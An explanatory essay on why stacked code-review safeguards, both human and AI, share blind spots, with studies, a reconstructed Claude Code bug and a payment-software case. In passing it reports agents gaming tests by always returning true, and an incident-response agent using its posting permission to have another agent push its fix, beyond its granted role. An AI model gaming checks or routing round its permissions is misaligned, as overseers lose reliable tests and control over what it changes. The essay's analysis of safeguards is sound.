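This suggests an easy precaution, giving the reviewer the code in a new conversation as somebody else's work. But a new conversation can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Tsui also collected real errors that models had made and not corrected. The same models caught only 4% to 11% of these errors when they appeared in a user's message. Changing the apparent author helped much more with the artificial errors, perhaps because those were often trivial.

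Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Newer models that reason before answering have seen many examples of self-correction in training, so their blind spot is probably smaller. That would make them better at reconsidering their own work, but not necessarily at finding errors that they don't recognise as errors.

### Why checks share blind spots

Students in 1986 and AI agents 40 years later both had trouble with the geometry in the same specification, which suggests that some problems are hard for people and AI alike. The agents had learned from text that people wrote, so the two groups are not entirely independent, but a model's training data cannot explain the students' mistakes. A test that compares the circle formula with a slow but reliable calculation could catch an error in the formula even if every reviewer finds the formula convincing.

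Ambiguous specifications also cause shared failures. Another launch condition concerns the angle formed by three points, and the specification doesn't make clear whether to measure the inside or outside angle. Both readings lead to the same decision in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes lead to different ones because the specification also requires programs to treat nearly equal numbers as equal. Programs from one Gemini model failed for this reason, though they contained no obvious mistake.

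Ron and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weak points in the specification. The circle mistake fits that explanation less well, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer. A clearer specification would probably fix the angle problem for every agent, but an agent could still use the wrong formula for circles even if the specification were clear.

Ambiguity is particularly dangerous in code review because the author, the tester and the reviewer often start from the same description. For example, if that description doesn't say how to price combined discounts, all three may make the same wrong guess.

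Shared training data is the hardest cause to test because developers rarely disclose their data. Tsui provides some direct evidence. In five public datasets for training models to follow instructions, the typical example contained no word that signals a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. Models from different developers can therefore share a weakness when their training examples leave out the same thing. Models can also be trained on another model's output. The Decider's developer trained it on labels from an OpenAI model, and one of the judges that repeated the Decider's errors was another OpenAI model from the same series.

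Results differ on whether better models fail more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed less like other models, apparently because they avoided simple faults that the weaker ones shared. Kim looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured whether they chose the same wrong option, while Nogueira measured whether two faulty programs failed the same tests. Better models could therefore make fewer mistakes together while the mistakes that remain are more alike. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, so extending either trend to them would be a guess.

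### What dependent checks are still worth

Combined checks rarely need to be perfectly independent. An extra check is worth having if it stops enough bad changes to justify its cost, and it may also save money. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, a cascade that began with Jev matched the best language model at less than half the cost on seven of the nine sets of material.

Ron and colleagues argue for majority voting. They formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs (17,296 groups) and used each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, while the worst single program failed on 10,469. Voting is therefore useful to a company that can't tell in advance which program is the bad one.

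Much of the improvement in the average came from outvoting that one bad program. Without it, the average would have been 173 failures for a single program and about 123 for a group, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%. The improvement was also far smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. In that case, the expected 115 joint failures would have been spread over 1,128 pairs of programs, or about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so it would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million instead of 131.

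However, teams usually require a code change to pass every check, not just a majority, so one objection can stop it. The equivalent for the three programs would be to stop and ask a person whenever their answers differ. A wrong answer would then be accepted only if all three programs gave it. Given the pattern of failures described above, this could happen on at most 20 inputs in a million on average, which makes three dependent programs look much better than they do in a vote. The drawback is more interruptions, because any one faulty program can raise a false alarm.

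In about 5% of the groups, though, all three programs came from the 18 that failed on the same 419 inputs. If they also gave the same wrong answers, a user would see all three agree on those inputs, just as they did on the inputs they got right.

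## How one check weakens another

The 48 programs ran separately, so none could affect how another worked, but the checks on a code change are rarely that isolated. By the time a reviewer opens the change, the page may already show that every test has passed and that an AI reviewer has commented on one of the files. If this changes how the reviewer reads the code, the checks can fail together even if they share no blind spots.

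The reviewer may take the passing tests as proof that the code works and only skim it. Psychologists call this excessive trust in a tool's output automation bias. Or the reviewer may study the file a tool commented on and neglect the others, which is called anchoring. When two reviewers know that they will both read a change, each may leave the difficult part to the other, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility.

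### How an extra check can let more through

The calculations so far assume that each check's miss rate is fixed. If so, adding a check can never increase the joint miss rate, because the new check can only stop faulty changes that would otherwise get through. The assumption fails if the new check makes a person less careful.

Suppose a human reviewer working alone misses 40 of every 100 bad changes. The team then adds an AI reviewer, which stops 50 of the 100 before the person sees them. If the person still misses 40% of the rest, 20 bad changes get through. If the AI's approval makes the person less careful and they miss 60%, 30 get through. At 80%, 40 get through, the same number as without the AI reviewer, and above 80% the result is worse than without it.

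In this example, the person's miss rate would have to double to cancel the AI reviewer's benefit, so adding an AI reviewer will often be worthwhile. But the team can't assume that the person's miss rate will stay the same after the change. When the team plants defects to measure how often all the checks miss the same defect, it should show reviewers the same test results and AI comments they see in ordinary work.

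### Trusting a tool's verdict

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation bias and on complacency, where people monitor an automated tool too little. It found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A reviewer with a long queue is in that position, so overload may also increase reliance on tools.

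A reviewer who trusts a tool too much may overlook a bug because the tool didn't flag it (an error of omission) or follow the tool's bad advice (an error of commission). One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed had seen errors of commission. An AI reviewer would leave a comment that looked plausible but made no sense, and people would introduce problems by changing the code to match.

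In the survey by Newman's team, 89% of respondents had checked whether AI comments on changes they were reviewing were valid or relevant. This protects against bad advice but not against omissions, because there is no comment to check when the AI misses a bug. Omissions seem to be common. 54% of respondents found at least half the time that the AI comments had missed an important issue, and 46% worried as often that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents reported helpful ways to deal with other problems, such as imprecise or long-winded comments, but reported none for overreliance.

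These answers are self-reported, and Rahman and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on how concerns about over-trust affect reviewers' actual decisions.

Several studies have examined how people treat code that an AI wrote, but none of those discussed here tests how people review code that an AI has already checked. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code labelled with the author's seniority ("Level 1" or "Principal") and whether the author had used AI. The seniority label biased participants' ratings, but the AI label did not. Eye-tracking results conflict. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) cites a study in which AI-generated code received less visual attention, whereas Khojah and colleagues found that people looked longer at passages labelled as AI-written.

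### Starting from an AI's comments

The best experiment on that question, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all professionals. The researchers planted between one and seven flaws in each of several small programs, which had 75 to 528 lines of Java or Python. Most of the flaws made the code harder to maintain, but some made it give wrong results, such as converting numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

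Developers did a third of the reviews without help. For another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, extend or discard. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted flaw. The researchers had written this review but told the developers that it was generated automatically.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Review listing every planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
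| Issues in the final review, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted flaws found | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines of code that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments reported more issues but found no more of the planted flaws. The additional issues were mostly minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers gave the planted flaws an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other findings 1.6. Starting from an AI review didn't save time, even when the review was complete, because reviewers had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

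GPT-4's own reviews had identified 42% of the planted flaws on average. If reviewers had kept those and found half of the remainder, as they did when working alone, they would have found about 71%:

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71.

Instead, the reviewers found 50%. Tufano and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, because reviewers concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed to and found almost no planted flaws beyond those. The line counts support this explanation. Three people who reviewed the Java number converter without help raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented. Three people who started from GPT-4's review raised only three such issues.

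Shared blind spots could produce the same 50%, though. If GPT-4 found only flaws that people would have found anyway, its review would add nothing, even if every reviewer read the whole program attentively. The experiment is also small. The results of its main statistical model are consistent with the GPT-4 review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted flaw, and doubling them would raise detection from 50% to 67%. The evidence that AI comments redirect attention is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people miss more bugs.

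An earlier experiment found no such harm from comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, had 85 developers review code, some of whom could see an existing comment about a bug. When the comment concerned a type of bug that reviewers don't normally consider, those who saw it were more likely to find another bug of the same type and no worse at finding other types. A single comment may work as a reminder, while a full list of issues may give the impression that the search is over. This would reconcile the two results, but nobody has tested it directly.

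Tufano's team suggests withholding the AI review until the human reviewer has submitted their own comments, but developers may not like this. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred to have the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

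AI suggestions can also take up reviewers' time without making them less careful. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a Meta tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a proposed fix for the author. In a randomised trial in late 2024, reviews took longer when reviewers could see these fixes, because reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The delay disappeared once Meta collapsed the fixes for reviewers, who could still click to open them.

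All these experiments used tools that are now well out of date. When Yang and colleagues warned against over-trusting AI reviews in October 2026, their evidence from controlled experiments was still the GPT-4 study. Current AI reviewers find far more bugs, so the condition in which participants received a complete review is more relevant than it was in 2024. Those participants kept almost every comment. That works well when the comments are correct and complete, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a single serious flaw that a very good reviewer had missed.

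### Leaving it to somebody else

At Meta, the author of a change can ask a whole team to review it instead of naming a person. The company suspected that each team member would assume someone else would do the review. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports an experiment that the company ran with 12,500 authors in spring 2023. For half of them, whenever they assigned a change only to a team, the system also assigned one person, picked at random from the three reviewers it ranked as most suitable. Naming a person cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%. The time people spent looking at each change did not differ significantly.

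This is strong evidence that sharing responsibility among a group can weaken it, and the remedy takes almost no effort. But the experiment measured delay, so it doesn't show whether people who share a review miss more bugs than people who know the decision is theirs alone.

Research on industrial inspection comes closer to that question. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, define social loafing as putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, which studies two people inspecting the same images in turn, says loafing is more likely when the partner performs well. Earlier studies found no loafing when the partner was moderately reliable, and people sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor one.

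If human code reviewers behave in the same way, they will check least carefully when the AI reviewer before them is at its best. The best AI reviewers also let the fewest bad changes through, so the overall result might still be good. But the remaining bad changes would be the ones that are hard to spot, and they would reach a person who had learned not to expect any.

Interviews with software engineers are more mixed. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers described quality as a shared duty when colleagues reviewed their code. When a language model reviewed it, they felt personally responsible for judging its advice, which is the opposite of diffusion. Some of Newman's interviewees had different experiences, and one complained that authors now submit whatever the agent produced and expect other people to be "the checks and balances". In the survey, 45% of respondents said that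 at least half the time they saw AI comments the author had not engaged with. An author who ignores these comments may be counting on the human reviewer, who may assume that the author has dealt with them.

### Who reads the tests?

A person who reads a test can catch errors that running it will never reveal. The test that expects a student with a voucher to pay −£2 passes on the faulty price function, but anyone who looks at the expected result should see that it is wrong. But reviewers often give test files little attention.

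In *When Testing Meets Code Review* (2018), Spadini, Aniche and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 reviews from three large open-source projects. When a change contained both tests and production code (the code that users run), reviewers commented on 43% of the production files and 29% of the test files. When a change contained only one of them, reviewers commented on 44% of production files and 48% of test files. Reviewers will therefore examine tests, but tend to neglect them when there is also production code to read. Test files were no less likely than production files to have defects later.

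In interviews with 12 developers, one said he would prefer to read the tests first, but that tests usually check what the author implemented instead of what the author should have implemented. He was describing tests written by people, but tests written by language models years later had the same flaw.

Automation may have further reduced the attention reviewers give to tests. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied six open-source projects before and after they adopted GitHub Actions, which can run tests automatically on every change. If passing tests make reviewers less careful, comments on test files might drop after adoption.

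The results depend on which projects are included. Across all six, the balance of comments between production and test files did not shift significantly. When the code editor VSCode was excluded, the odds of a production file receiving a comment, relative to a test file, rose by about 39% immediately after adoption. Only 236 of VSCode's 24,796 comments concerned test files. Treating it as a special case was reasonable, but the researchers excluded it only after seeing how much it differed, which weakens the finding. The share of test files that received comments fell sharply in two projects, Pandas and Spark. In three others, it was already so low that a fall would have been hard to see.

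Sun and colleagues also read 385 comments on test files from before adoption and 385 from after. Comments about defects in the tests fell from roughly 28 to 14, but the overall mix of topics did not change significantly. Reviewers may also have had good reason to comment less, since they no longer needed to ask whether the tests would run.

This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring whether passing tests make reviewers less careful. Researchers could run a simple, direct experiment by giving two groups the same faulty change, showing only one group that all the tests had passed, and counting how many people in each group found the fault. Until somebody does this, the idea that passing tests weaken human review is plausible but unproven.

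### A bug that passed every check at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, explains why some users had found Claude Code, the company's coding agent, forgetful and repetitive. It describes in unusual detail a bug that had passed a long series of checks.

When Claude works on a task, the program keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation and sends it with each new request, so the model has access to the reasons for its earlier edits. To save money and time, Anthropic stores recently processed text in a temporary cache and deletes it after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after a long break therefore has to wait while the model processes the whole conversation again.

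On March 26, Anthropic released a change to make this cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program would remove the old reasoning once, when the user returned, and then go back to keeping all new reasoning. Because of a bug, it went on removing reasoning with every request for the rest of the session. Anthropic's account does not include the code, but these lines would have much the same effect:

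```
if minutes_idle > 60:
    clear_old_reasoning = True

if clear_old_reasoning:
    keep_only_latest_reasoning()
```

Nothing sets `clear_old_reasoning` back to `False`, so a single long break affects everything that follows. Claude kept working, but with less and less memory of why it was doing what it was doing. The deletions also kept making the cached text unusable, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

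The change had passed multiple human and automated reviews, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's staff. It had also passed unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, and end-to-end tests, which run the whole program as a user would.

Tests could easily miss this bug. A test had to simulate a break of more than an hour, which few tests would do by chance. The first request after the break would still look right, because the program was supposed to remove old reasoning at that point, so the test also had to continue the session and check later requests. It would need to inspect the stored reasoning as well, since a model that has lost its earlier reasoning can still answer a simple question well.

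Reviewers had a different difficulty, because the bug involved the way Claude Code manages conversations, the interface through which it calls the model, and the model's reasoning feature. After finding the cause, Anthropic ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty changes again and gave it the other code repositories it needed to understand them. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used the older Opus 4.6.

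More context was therefore not enough for the older model, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the newer one would have succeeded without it. The company also knew by then which changes were faulty and which repositories mattered, which reviewers don't ordinarily know. Still, the result points to a practical cause of shared blind spots. If every reviewer sees only one repository, both people and AI models will struggle with a bug that depends on another, however differently they think. Anthropic responded by giving its AI reviewer access to more repositories.

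Internal use did not catch the bug because a separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Staff missed it even when they tested the version meant for the public, and closer attention might not have helped. An unrelated internal experiment with message queues also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use exactly the same version as its customers.

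Other problems also made the users' complaints harder to interpret. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, and users had already begun to complain that it seemed less intelligent. Because each problem affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the caching bug, and fixed it on April 10, 15 days after the bug was released.

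The case shows that many checks together can provide much less protection than their number suggests. It is weaker evidence of automation bias or diffusion of responsibility, because Anthropic doesn't describe how carefully anyone read the change or whether the passing tests reassured them. Missing context and a rare condition could explain the failure without any lapse in attention. Anthropic also doesn't say whether a person or an AI wrote the change, and one incident isn't enough to estimate a miss rate. A company can largely repair this kind of harm, and Anthropic reset its subscribers' usage limits.

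### A decline that only a broader evaluation revealed

A third problem came from a change to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Code review and unit tests do little to catch problems with such an instruction, because it contains no faulty logic. The relevant check is an evaluation, in which the model attempts a set of tasks with and without the new instruction.

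Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it on April 16. While investigating the complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The first evaluations may not have included the kinds of task on which the model got worse, or the drop may have been too small to detect. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of 500 tasks and the new instruction lowers this to 77%. If each version attempts a separate set of 500 tasks, chance alone will typically shift the difference between their scores by about 2.6 percentage points, so the two could easily look equally good. Each version would need about 2,900 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the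 drop. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number, but only if the tasks include the kind of work the instruction made worse.

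## Which further safeguards fail for different reasons

Every check before release missed the Claude Code bug, and Anthropic found it only because users complained. Review, tests and classifiers all depend on a person or a model recognising a bad change in advance, so a case nobody thought of can get past all of them. The most useful additional safeguards still work when nobody has recognised the flaw, whether they prevent harm, limit it or only reveal it afterwards.

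### A payment service with a rare bug

In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) examined his restaurant's payment software, which Claude models had written. The software has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment processor in agreement. The till has no direct link to the terminal, so it polls the processor every two seconds for updates.

Suppose an agent edits software like this so that staff can cancel a sale as soon as they have started it. A staff member presses the new button before the till's request to create the sale has reached the terminal. The terminal has nothing to cancel yet, and the till marks the sale as cancelled. When the request arrives, the terminal prompts for a card, the customer taps, and the processor takes the money. The till never records the payment, and nothing triggers it to check for one.

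Dubray found this fault in his own system and reproduced it by running the real code against an emulator, a program that imitates the processor. A reviewer could easily miss it, because the button and the cancellation both look sensible. Most tests would create the sale before cancelling it, so they would miss it too. A classifier could detect it, but only by accounting for a delay that appears nowhere in the change.

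### Restricted permissions

Permissions work without anyone having to judge the change. The database, network or payment processor rejects any request the software isn't authorised to make, whatever the reason for it. Permissions can therefore stop the invoice function from also sending a copy to a stranger, which ordinary tests miss. If the service can connect only to the company's own systems and its payment processor, it can't reach the stranger's server.

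The function that lets any customer download anyone's invoices is harder to stop, because the service needs to read every customer's invoices. It would help to narrow the permission so that the database releases only the logged-in customer's records. The database would then block requests for other customers' invoices even though the function doesn't check whose they are.

Permissions can't prevent the cancellation bug either, since the service exists to take card payments. But they can stop a repair from creating a new problem. An early version of Dubray's AI-written fix refunded customers automatically. The till has no separate refund rights for each employee, so this would have let all of them issue refunds. Dubray pointed this out, and the final version leaves refunds to the processor's website, which has its own logins.

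The agent that writes the code needs limits too. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends running agents in isolated environments, with restricted network access and credentials that cover only the current task. According to Clinton, the agent that investigates incidents at Anthropic can only write documents, post in company channels and read live logs. It used its permission to post, which sounds harmless, to ask another agent to push its fix.

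Permissions lose much of their independence if the agent can edit them. If the agent adds an address to the list of allowed destinations, the same reviewers and classifiers that check any other change have to catch the addition. OWASP therefore wants teams to flag AI-written changes that add network access to the build or release process.

### Gradual release, monitoring and reversal

In a gradual release, a team gives the new version to a small share of users and expands it if nothing goes wrong. This limits harm and tests the code under conditions nobody may have thought to simulate. An invoice function that works for three invoices might run out of memory when a real customer has 30,000. But a rare fault may not occur while the release is small.

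Suppose a payment company handles 200,000 sales a day, and the cancellation bug affects one sale in 20,000:

| Stage of release | Sales | Expected wrong charges | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of sales for a day | 2,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% of sales for a week | 14,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10% of sales for a week | 140,000 | 7 | 99.9% |
| All sales for a day | 200,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

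A team that moved on after a day at 1% would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even if a wrong charge occurred, monitoring would have to detect it.

Ordinary monitoring counts errors and slow responses, and the cancellation bug causes neither. A better monitor would compare the processor's charges with the till's payments every night and find charges that the till had never recorded, even if nobody had considered delayed messages. At the 10% stage, the bug would cause about one wrong charge a day, so the chance of at least one within two days would be 86%. The team could then stop the release after charging only a few customers wrongly.

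The same comparison would miss a different fault in Dubray's system. When the processor approved only part of a payment, the software sometimes recorded a $16.80 charge against a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid. Both lists would show $16.80. The monitor would also need to compare each payment with the price of the order to reveal the missing $5.

Reversal means putting the previous version back. It shortens the harm, but it can start only after somebody notices a problem. It works well against obvious faults, such as a page that stops loading for everyone. For the cancellation bug, it would prevent further wrong charges, but the company would still have to refund the customers it had already charged.

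Restoring the old code can't undo some kinds of harm. It can't recall leaked card details or bring back customer records that a change deleted at 2 pm. A midnight backup will restore most of those records, but not the entries made in the 14 hours before the deletion. A team needs a safeguard that prevents such losses, such as denying the service permission to delete records permanently.

### Tests written from the specification by someone else

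For the payment service, the specification might require that a cancelled sale never leave a customer charged without a record. A separate tester who hasn't seen the code doesn't know what order of messages it was written to handle, so they may try several, including the one that triggers the bug. The failed test would then stop the change before release.

As with hidden tests written by another AI, this safeguard fails if the tester and the author share a misunderstanding. Dubray's code and emulator came from the same author and AI models. When the till repeats a request, the real processor replies with an error that identifies the existing payment. The code looked for the identification number in a field that real replies don't contain, but the emulator included that field, so every test against it missed the problem.

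A single trial on the processor's own test system was enough to disprove the shared assumption, though it used no physical card terminal and covered only one version of the processor's interface. The code didn't recognise the real reply, so the software's procedure for recovering from repeated requests could never have run. Testing against the real outside service is a more independent check than testing against the team's imitation of it.

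### Machine-checked proof

In a machine-checked proof, a computer verifies each logical step from a description of a system to a property the system must have. Model checking is a related method that explores every state a simplified model of the system can reach. Dubray used a model checker with rules about payments. One of them says, in effect, that the following must never be true:

```
customer_charged
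and till_shows_cancelled_or_declined
and not payment_recorded
and not marked_for_recovery
```

The checker found a seven-step sequence that breaks this rule, which is the cancellation bug. The rule's author didn't have to think of the sequence. The original model had at most 103 states in any configuration, so checking them all took less than a second. Requiring this check before merging would have stopped the change.

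Larger projects also provide evidence that these methods find faults other checks miss. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that found 249 bugs in 48 systems whose parts run at the same time or on different machines, 200 of them through model checking. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) applied a form of model checking to the code itself and found three bugs that automated testing with unusual inputs and tools that watch for memory errors had missed in libraries already in use. In one, a number could grow too large for its storage and wrap round to a small value.

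A proof covers only what its specification states. Dubray's first model allowed one payment attempt per order, so it couldn't show a customer paying twice. A model with two attempts showed how this could happen. The till declines a payment that is still active, the customer taps, staff try again, and the second payment also succeeds. The restaurant's books show only one payment. Dubray's repair fixed this for sales started from the dashboard, but the checker then found that a double payment could also happen through the counter, which needed a second repair.

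The model can also differ from the software. Dubray replayed 101 recorded steps to check that the model's core matched the code, but had weaker evidence for the part of the model that represents the outside world. The model checker could not detect the misread error reply, because the model contained the same misunderstanding. A proof that a service records every payment correctly would still hold if the service also sent card numbers to a stranger, unless the specification ruled that out.

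*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) identifies specifications as the remaining risk in its own machine-checked work and states that nobody can prove a specification adequate. Reviewers of that project's specifications found real defects, including some in published standards. The programs that check proofs and translate code can also have bugs. People still need to read carefully, but proof lets them concentrate on the specification, where an omitted rule is easy to miss.

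### Should a person still read every change?

The AI team at StrongDM, a security software company, forbids people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains that ordinary tests weren't enough because agents took shortcuts such as always returning `true`. The team now often keeps its test scenarios outside the codebase, and a language model estimates how often the software would satisfy a user. StrongDM says people still specify what the software should do and correct problems at the level of the whole system.

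The team also built imitations of outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. It can also use them to test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services. But the imitations could mislead the team in the same way as Dubray's emulator if they repeat the code's misunderstandings. McCarthy gives no defect or incident rates, so his account is evidence that a team can build software this way, but it doesn't show how often that software fails. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) separately objects that existing regulation isn't prepared for this change in who is responsible for software.

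*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can now do everything human reviewers do, at lower cost. In a blog post, Monperrus gives the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". The growth in unread changes at the company that doubled its output supports his point about capacity. His case that agents are good enough to replace human reviewers is weaker. He presents no new experiment and relies partly on SWE-bench scores, which count some wrong patches as successes. AI reviewers also missed bugs in the tests by Yang and colleagues, which further weakens his case.

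Monperrus acknowledges that a model may miss the kinds of flaw it tends to write. To guard against missed defects, he proposes requiring several agents to agree before a merge, but this helps less when a flaw is hard for all of them to spot. He also keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, so his position is less absolute than his paper's title.

OWASP wants a developer to approve all AI-generated code before the merge and rejects AI approval as a substitute. Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used operating system, asks for less. In its *General Resolution* (2026), members voted for a statement that expects contributors to "understand, review, test" and, where appropriate, modify AI output. Contributors can meet that expectation by reviewing their own work. They don't have to disclose that they used AI, and a proposed ban failed. Newman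 and colleagues describe both organizations as requiring human review of every change, which is accurate for OWASP but overstates Debian's position.

Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* objects that Debian is relying on review, one of the first steps to disappear when the volume of code grows. The case for requiring human review rests more on accountability than on evidence that reviewers catch faults. Naming a responsible person is useful when something goes wrong, but the experiments with planted flaws show that even careful reviewers can approve serious faults. OWASP also warns that reviewers often concentrate on the requested change and miss edits elsewhere.

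Teams can also limit which changes reach reviewers. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that they have to do this when reviewers can't keep up. He cites Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes changes from contributors who aren't already trusted. His argument rests on how queues behave, and the arithmetic is sound. He also considers a future in which machines do most of the reviewing, but he says he doesn't know how to make that work and is firm only that people must remain accountable.

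Limiting the number of AI changes gives reviewers more time, but it can't supply knowledge they lack, and it gives up some of the output that AI makes possible. Teams can also reduce the burden on reviewers without limiting the number of changes. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 41% of respondents had used or seen a rule that authors must review their own changes before submitting them, and 27% ranked it among the two most helpful measures. Only 18% had used or seen a block on very large or complex changes.

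### Matching safeguards to the possible harm

Adding checks takes time and creates false alarms. Suppose a team puts 10,000 changes a month through five checks, each of which wrongly flags 2% of good changes. If the false alarms are independent, about 9.6% of good changes get at least one flag. At 20 minutes per flagged change, clearing them takes about 320 hours a month. Gradual release also adds days of waiting.

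The team could instead apply all five checks to the 5% of changes that could do the most harm, and one check to the rest. Clearing false alarms would then take about 80 hours. Anthropic's sorting of code by risk, which Clinton describes, follows the same principle.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta has tried on a large scale. It scores how likely each change is to cause an incident and has an AI reviewer examine most of the low-scoring ones. The AI reviewer can approve a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The system excludes code subject to US financial-reporting law, and Meta limits how many changes some automated sources can merge each day. Changes written by bots wait for a set period before merging, so a person can still reject them.

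The system had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. These changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate for other changes, and programmers reverted them a third as often. Their median review time was 35% shorter than that of changes reviewed by people. This is good evidence that Meta can automate review of the changes it selects without an obvious rise in incidents.

The system deliberately selects low-risk changes, so its results don't show that automated review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, leaving the other 40% among the changes that look safer. The flagged changes would then be 13.5 times as likely as the others to cause an incident, whoever reviewed them.

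A sorting system is therefore another classifier that can miss risky changes. The "Nothing overdue" edit would probably have looked low-risk. Limiting what the nightly job can do would protect paying customers even if the sorting failed. For example, the company could require a person's approval before the job suspends more than 20 customers in one night. The faulty change could still have suspended 20 customers, and a night with 21 justified suspensions would cause a false alarm, but the company wouldn't need to predict which edit would go wrong.
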